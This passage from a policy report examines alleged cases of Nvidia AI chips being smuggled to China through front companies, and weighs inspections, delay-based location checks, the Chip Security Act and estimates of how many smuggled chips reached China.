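Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped find the inspectors and agreed to make sure they did not mention China. He is also accused of helping to invent a story about the customer to tell BIS. For another batch of chips, he allegedly told an employee not to use the false labels because they would look suspicious. The inspectors approved the New Jersey chips, the $1 million arrived in a government account, and agents were waiting when the smugglers came with three trucks.

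Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on the case in early 2026. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity, paperwork and compliance. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part.

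### Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer

Prosecutors allege that two owners of Janford Realtor, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used the Tampa, Florida, company to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never handled a property deal. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four planned exports. The first two took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

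The supplier, Brian Raymond of Alabama, is also a defendant. He owned a distributor with a licence to sell Nvidia chips, according to the indictment as described by Fortune (2025). Maruccia (2025) reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that his company allegedly received $2 million from Janford. In May 2025 Ho tried to rename Janford "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, have faced conspiracy and export charges since November 2025, and these remain allegations.

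The California case is larger but newer. On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he and unnamed associates allegedly sent the servers to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and then on to China, where the buyers included the Chinese government. They allegedly used false papers naming end users and destinations that needed no licence at the time. Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. He had not been convicted by December.

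Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. In March 2026 they charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*. One of the few known sentences so far came in June 2026, when a Californian court gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). This was apparently the case involving the exporter ALX Solutions.

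### The four main cases side by side

Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted their own parts. Everything else in this table is the prosecutors' account.

| | Super Micro | Operation Gatekeeper | Janford Realtor | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | Company-1, a buyer in Southeast Asia | Hao Global, a dormant Texas company | Janford, a property company with no property deals | None reported; Lui owned Earthmade |
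| False paperwork | End-user records and data-centre leases | End users; goods declared as "adapters" or "Computer Servers" | Contracts and shipping papers | End users and destinations |
| Relabelling | Serial-number stickers on dummies; unmarked boxes for the real servers | "SANDKYAN" over Nvidia's name | None reported | None reported |
| Transit country | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Singapore and Malaysia; later Canada | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia and Singapore |
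| Payment route | Company-1 to Super Micro, through banks in New York | Over $50 million from China, partly through intermediaries in other Asian countries | Over $3.89 million in wires from China | Not reported |
| What exposed it | Not announced | BIS stopped a shipment in Atlanta; a tip led agents to the warehouse | Not announced; agents stopped two exports | Not reported |
| Latest known status | Sun guilty; Liaw pleads not guilty; Chang at large | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; Gong and Yuan plead not guilty | Four people charged | Lui charged |

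### Which checks could have caught them earlier?

Checking electricity use would have been a good way to test Company-1. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need roughly 21 megawatts before cooling. The defendants could forge a lease, but an auditor who called the landlord and asked the power company about the site would have been harder to fool.

Keeping the servers in a warehouse was a warning sign. If the 2,107 servers had been real, Company-1 would have been storing more than $600 million of hardware while newer models reduced its value. Data centres often open late, so this would not have proved diversion, but it was a good reason to switch on a random sample of the machines. That would have exposed the dummies, because they did not work.

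American export filings would have helped much less. They would have accurately shown Super Micro sending servers to its own site in Taiwan, but not the next flight. If Company-1 was in Thailand, it would now need a licence under the November 2026 rule, so BIS could ask about power and leases before anything shipped. Super Micro could also have strengthened its own holds by allowing only someone outside sales to lift them or choose the auditor. Its compliance staff were rightly suspicious, but the people who wanted the sales allegedly got around them.

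Lenovo's customer, Hao Global, was easier to check. It had been inactive for a decade and was ordering $160 million worth of chips from an empty office. A visit or a look at its accounts should have raised questions, and Lenovo could have contacted the supposed end users itself. In Lenovo's defence, a sale to an American company for use in America needs no export licence, so sellers have less reason to look closely. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the question to ask is whether Lenovo should have done more.

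Hao Global's bank had better evidence than the seller, Lenovo. Lenovo saw a $1.5 million deposit from a Texas company, while the bank could see that the same sum had come from a Hong Kong logistics firm two days earlier. Customs officers could also have compared descriptions with prices. Lenovo charged about $180,000 for each baseboard in the first deal, far more than an ordinary adapter costs. A smuggler who declares "adapters" has to lie about the value too, and the invoice or insurance policy may show the real figure.

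BIS also had a chance to act, because it stopped the Atlanta shipment on 24 February 2025, before Hao Global arranged on 14 March to collect more chips from Lenovo. The stopped shipment was an obvious red flag if Lenovo knew about it. If Lenovo didn't know, BIS could have told it, although investigators sometimes keep quiet to see where the next shipment goes.

In the Janford case, Raymond was the immediate seller, so his questions to the buyer would have been useless if he was part of the scheme. The companies that supplied him were better placed to ask who was buying. A property company that orders supercomputers should be able to say which building they are for. Janford's bank could also have asked why a Florida estate agency was receiving millions of dollars from China.

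Earthmade is harder to judge because little of the evidence is public. BIS had no licence application to review. But if the servers left the United States under Earthmade's name, there should have been export filings, and BIS could have asked Malaysian and Singaporean customs whether the machines had arrived and left again. For servers worth $300 million, even a few such requests would have been worthwhile.

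Payments from China are the most common sign of smuggling in these cases, since they also turned up at ALX Solutions. They are less useful for catching a buyer like Company-1, which paid for $2.5 billion worth of servers in its own name. The best source may then be someone who knows about the scheme. The New Jersey warehouse was discovered because someone reported it, apparently without any reward, and Grunewald argues that BIS should be able to pay people for such reports.

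## Can inspections or location checks show where chips are?

Smugglers can forge every document that travels with a chip, so governments also look for ways to check the chip itself after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the United States could put in place within about a year. In this table, the entries for effectiveness and intrusiveness are based on their ratings, and those for cost are based on their descriptions.

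| Method | What it proves | Effectiveness | Cost | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | The papers agree on buyer, quantity and route | Low | Low; software can do much of the review | Low | Forged papers can agree too |
| Site visit | The machines examined were there that day | High | High; needs travel and trained staff | High | The operator can prepare for an announced visit |
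| Remote video | The machines on camera appear to be at the site | Medium | Lower than a visit | Moderate | The operator can stage the scene or generate the video with AI |
| Random return requests | The owner can produce a particular chip within a day or two | High | Moderate; needs shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Moderate | Useless without a full list of chips |
| Delay-based location verification | A particular chip is within a certain distance of a known place | High | Low per chip | Low | The chip must be switched on and connected |

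BIS could carry out these checks itself, make exporters do them or accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### Visits and video

Before a site visit, the operator sends a list of its chips with their serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will show the inspectors around. The inspectors then pick a random sample of machines and compare the serial numbers with the records. Because people can move stickers, as with the Super Micro dummies, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to look for tampering and test that the equipment works. Better still, the inspectors could switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key that the manufacturer built in. This takes longer, so they would use it to confirm the results of a quicker check.

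Even a thorough inspection covers only one site on one day. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, relied heavily on visits to known sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspectors could similarly approve a data centre in Johor without knowing about chips in a nearby warehouse.

Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. The operator can install fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. These requests make it harder to substitute a recording or generated video for the live feed.

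*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more sceptical of several of these methods. CSET's researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them told Tavenner (2026), in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Video, mail-in inspections and inventory software did not meet the security criterion.

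This conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for random return requests, in which owners send chips in for inspection. They acknowledge that an owner could send a replica or put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Staff could guard against this by switching on each returned chip and checking its built-in key. The high rating seems defensible with this check, but an embassy would need suitable equipment and someone who can use it.

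### Random checks and the list they depend on

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to find out that many are missing. If a share *m* of a company's chips has gone and an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them have gone to China. Each time an inspector picks a chip at random to check, there is a 90% chance that it is still there. The chance that 30 such checks all find the chip in place is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector finds at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. The result would be nearly the same for a company with 100,000 chips if 10% were missing, so inspectors can check a much smaller share of a large fleet.

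Small losses are much harder to detect. If only 1% of the chips are missing, 30 checks have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and an inspector needs roughly 300 checks to raise that chance to 95%. A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the loss. If 3 of 30 checked chips are missing, the estimate is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as repair, so its absence is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

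With random return requests, BIS could check a sample of chips without sending inspectors to the site. It would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check the chips and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

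They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend owners a spare while it has their chip. The disruption may be somewhat greater than this rate suggests, because several chips usually share a board and removing one can take the whole server out of use.

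Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A smuggled chip could still arrive in time, since a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But the smuggler would have to remove it from a working server in China and get it back through customs, and do so again whenever BIS picked another missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier, whose records could show where the parcel started.

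All of this depends on a registry, a central list of chips by serial number. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the think tank where Grunewald works, suggests that each entry include the buyer and the place where the chip is installed. Without a registry, BIS has nothing to draw a random sample from. If the operator supplies its own list, it can leave out the chips it has sold. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in the example are missing and the operator lists only the other 9,000, all 30 checks will succeed.

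BIS has no such registry. It could start one with sales records from Nvidia and the server builders, but would have to update it whenever a chip changed hands, even in a sale between two foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. CSET proposes that one body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, whoever owns it. This seems better than relying on each successive owner to report, because an owner who diverts a chip has a reason not to report it.

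### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, uses the time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A delay-based check has four steps:

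1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key. The chip can use the key to sign messages without revealing it, and others can check the signature.
2. A "landmark" server, whose location the verifier knows, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, a recording of an earlier reply won't work.
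4. The server stops the timer and works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the limit is:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A 5-millisecond round trip allows 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment delays the signal. The round trip also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

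If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a 500 km limit rules out China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away. It does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 500 km. The method therefore works well for checking whether a chip has been moved from Southeast Asia to China, and less well for enforcing a licence that names one building. It is also harder to use in Taiwan. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a reply would have to arrive in under two milliseconds to rule out China.

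IAPS worked through an example with real network measurements. A signal between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a Tokyo chip within 933 km of a server in Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. The area within that distance includes much of China but also all of Japan, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further.

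Replies are often slow even when no one is trying to hide a chip's location. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical note that builds on the IAPS study of the same name, recommends dealing with delays by taking a series of measurements, typically 20, and using the shortest time. It would flag a chip only if suspicious results continued for hours or days.

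A skilled and well-funded owner could still fake a chip's location. However, *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank FAI, argues that having to do so for thousands of chips would deter large data centres.

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud service, so neither the chips nor the landmarks needed special hardware. It shows that the measurement is possible on chips already in use, but not how well a national system would work against owners trying to defeat it.

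Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that would run the check, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the second figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. IAPS originally expected several dozen servers to be enough and the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

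Even the highest annual estimate is only about the price of 40 eight-chip AI servers. These estimates cover the technology, but not the work of keeping the registry and investigating alerts. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Investigators would still need to visit some sites, because a late reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one behind a slow connection in Penang.

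### Nvidia's own software

In late 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software for customers to monitor their fleets of chips. Nvidia presented it as a management tool, but The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that the software could also infer which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

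The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's server that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Anyone can inspect the program's source code. It works with the H100 and H200 and with the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, but only the newer chips have a built-in cryptographic check of their identity. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could do more for its older chips, which are involved in most of the smuggling cases.

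On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as neoclouds, would have to use Fleet Intelligence software. They will use it to show BIS auditors what chips they have and where. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May.

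Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites itself, but gave no details of penalties.

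The announcement covers an important group of customers but not the front companies in the smuggling cases, most of which didn't run a cloud business. It also puts Nvidia in charge of finding out whether its own customers have broken the rules. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

### The Chip Security Act

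The US Congress has been considering a bill that would require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the House bill in March 2026. Some websites wrongly reported that Congress had passed it.

The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The 2025 bill had allowed 180 days. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

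Under the act, Commerce would decide which checks to require, and they need not be delay-based. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and companies' own statements as alternatives. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not say that they must be random or unannounced. An operator that knows the date of an inspection in advance can borrow chips for the day.

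In July 2026 senators included the act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

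Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November increased support for including chip controls in the final package. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House leaders of both parties backed including them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills.

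The act still had to pass Congress on 4 December, when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the defence package within days. The act's chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But a year earlier Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from the defence bill.

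Eastland describes the requirement in the final version as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" could matter a great deal, because CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. CSET wants companies to be free to try different methods at first, but only ones that meet all four of its criteria. If Commerce accepts an inventory list that the operator fills in, the act will add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

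### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use the technology, so it is hard to call it infeasible. "Untested" is fairer, at least for a system that must work against uncooperative owners. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* reported that Google already tracks its own AI chips, but Google has no reason to evade its own tracking.

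In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer argues that tracking could create new security vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted American companies while doing little to stop Chinese developers. He prefers better customer vetting and closer oversight of resellers and cloud services. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, The Decoder reports. That depends on how well Nvidia writes the software, since any program that communicates with an outside server gives attackers a possible target. Some researchers want location checks to rely less on stored keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified chips by their hardware characteristics, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

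Some of the argument is about a "kill switch", a separate feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check doesn't need one. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says that the act prohibits kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring them, which would leave Nvidia free to add one.

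China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, or hidden ways into its chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Supporters of location checks say the method gives only a rough position and does not expose the data on the chip. This is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, but most of the chips in question are not supposed to be in China anyway. Distrust is a more serious problem for licensed sales of the H200 to China, and for buyers elsewhere who share China's doubts.

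Nvidia fears that such buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer replies that Huawei's chips remain far behind in quality and quantity. IAPS argues that reliable checks could even help trade by reducing the need for export bans and licence requirements covering whole countries. An honest data-centre operator in Malaysia should find it easier to answer a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur than to wait for an American licence. Washington has not yet offered to waive licences for buyers who accept such checks.

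The hardest practical problem is that chips cannot respond to location checks while they are offline. Chips are offline in a crate or a warehouse, which is when most of the known smuggling took place, and some lawful data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund points out that the act would let these data centres use physical audits instead, and the technical note would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service.

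If a smuggler never connected a chip to a landmark server, the method couldn't show where the chip was. But with a registry, BIS would know which chip hadn't made contact and who was supposed to have it. BIS could set a deadline for new chips to make contact after delivery and visit buyers who missed it. Some buyers would miss it only because they were waiting for a data centre to open, but Company-1 would also have missed it.

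## How many restricted chips have reached China?

BIS has no registry of chips, so nobody can count the restricted ones in China. Researchers estimate the number from court papers, press reports and trade records. The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

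The H100e is a unit of computing power. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100e and a B200 as about two and a half, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts this rented computing power at about 1 million H100e, though with even less confidence than its figure for smuggling.

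Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips that allegedly left the lawful supply chain and the other based on sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates ought to be similar.

### From alleged diversions to a total

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative reporting. Epoch left out diversions known to have failed, and the rest add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

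Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch lists 141,000 H100e for Super Micro, which corresponds to all $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought. It lists 111,000 for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, based on a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia found at its sites. The other ten cases total less than 30,000.

Both of the big numbers are uncertain. Prosecutors give a firm value for only about a fifth of the Super Micro servers, but they say that most of Company-1's servers ended up in China. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted. Nobody has shown in court that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, so Epoch assumes that between zero and 50,000 of them did. If none did, the total from the listed allegations falls by about 40%. Epoch also reduces the total by about a fifth to allow for reports that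 are wrong or exaggerated.

Then it has to account for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = true detected diversion ÷ detection rate

Suppose 200,000 H100e of the alleged diversion really happened and reached China. The total depends on what share of all smuggling that represents.

| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 250,000 H100e |
| 60% | 333,000 H100e |
| 25% | 800,000 H100e |
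| 10% | 2 million H100e |

Epoch uses a median rate of about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Using 60% rather than 80% as the maximum rate raises the low end of the estimated total by a third.

Epoch's diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate. At a detection rate of 25%, the median implies about 130,000 H100e of true detected diversion, less than half of what Epoch listed. Dividing that 130,000 by detection rates of 80% and 10% gives about 160,000 and 1.3 million, a range that covers most of Epoch's interval.

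There is little evidence for choosing a detection rate. Epoch drew on studies of other crimes, which found that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than crimes such as drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This is plausible for a scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one, but less convincing for a broker who sends two servers a month and never appears in an audit.

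Detection can also come late. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, Earthmade Computer allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. The Justice Department announced the case in October 2026, five months after Epoch published its list. Some of the smuggling that Epoch treated as undetected will presumably appear in other indictments, which will raise the detection rate for 2024 and 2025.

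### Sellers in China

The resale estimate is possible because the trade is fairly open. Lawyers told the Financial Times that people in China can legally receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips if they pay the border tariffs (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, 2025). Sellers can therefore advertise, and journalists can contact them.

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Information, an American technology publication, reported an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. A broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company and rented data-centre space there, so that the chips would be in the right place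 if Nvidia came to inspect.

The market apparently grew after the US government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips over the next three months, with the B200 the most popular and the easiest to find. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of this.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) had already used this kind of reporting to estimate how many chips were smuggled. They multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips a year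 each, give a total of 120,000 chips for the year. The low and high ends give about 8,000 and 1.8 million.

Sales per seller are the weakest number here. Grunewald and Fist found that press reports implied an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, but they used this as the low end of their range because a few reported orders were much larger. If 200 were the true average, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips. Their choice is defensible because a single order of 2,400 chips exceeds the yearly sales of a dozen small sellers, but journalists are more likely to hear about large orders.

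The number of sellers is uncertain too. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips and servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake and that one seller may run several shops. If one seller supplies another, the multiplication also counts the same server twice.

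They added another channel, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large numbers of chips and send some of them to China. They put the chance that smugglers used this channel on a large scale in 2024 at only 20%. The allegations against Megaspeed and Company-1 have since made large single buyers look more important than this estimate implied.

Epoch kept the CNAS range for the number of sellers in 2024, widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, and allowed for some sellers having much larger sales while the H20 was unavailable. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips went through such sellers, so it scaled up the result to include buyers who made their own arrangements. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

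### Do the estimates confirm each other?

Epoch combined its two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and averaging the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging the draws raises the median.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because extreme draws for both rarely occur together. This assumes that their errors are independent, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear on Epoch's resale list, and the sellers described by the Financial Times stocked Super Micro servers, some of which may have come from Company-1. Epoch doesn't add the two totals together, so this overlap does not inflate the result directly. But both estimates could be wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is probably wider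 than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The agreement between Epoch and earlier researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 H100e (about 140,000 chips) | 13,000 to 599,000 H100e | Press reports; number of sellers × sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e | CNAS for 2024; Financial Times and Super Micro for 2025 |
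| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | Alleged diversions; CNAS method for sellers |

Epoch converted the CNAS figure to H100e by assuming that about a third of the chips were A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of the same 140,000 chips as a full H100e. It then ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The simulation had given 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30%.

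All three estimates therefore use the CNAS method or its result, and mostly the same newspaper articles. Any reason to doubt the CNAS assumption about sales per seller is also a reason to doubt all three. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation. Their estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000.

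Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses the mirror method to compare Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap well, because the exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs, but the importer can tell Chinese customs the truth, as the trade is legal in China.

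At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 chips. This estimate covers only one transit country and does not depend on any assumption about how much smuggling is detected. Part of the gap could be innocent, because sales of ordinary servers through Singapore can also make the two countries' figures disagree. Even with a generous allowance for this, a total of only a few tens of thousands of chips is hard to reconcile with the trade data.

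### Why public records show so few chips

Researchers who look for individual chips find far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

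The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 more, for a total of about 500 chips, or a thousandth of Epoch's estimate. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about two-thirds of the value of all the shipments.

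C4ADS counts only chips named in public documents, and it says its totals almost certainly understate the true volume. Chinese universities publish their purchases, but private technology companies, which buy most AI chips, don't have to. C4ADS can identify a shipment in trade data only if somebody described it honestly, so it would not have counted the chips shipped as "adapters" in Operation Gatekeeper.

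Other searches of this kind have found similarly small quantities. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records in November 2026. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, these included a purchase of two H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military and is on the Entity List. The records did not show where the supplier got the chips.

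Procurement records can also overstate smuggling. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) points out that they name the winning bidder but do not prove that anything arrived. Plans are even weaker evidence. Quartz reported that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts, but this does not show that they had the chips. Some of the restricted models in China are also there lawfully. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought almost 200,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls.

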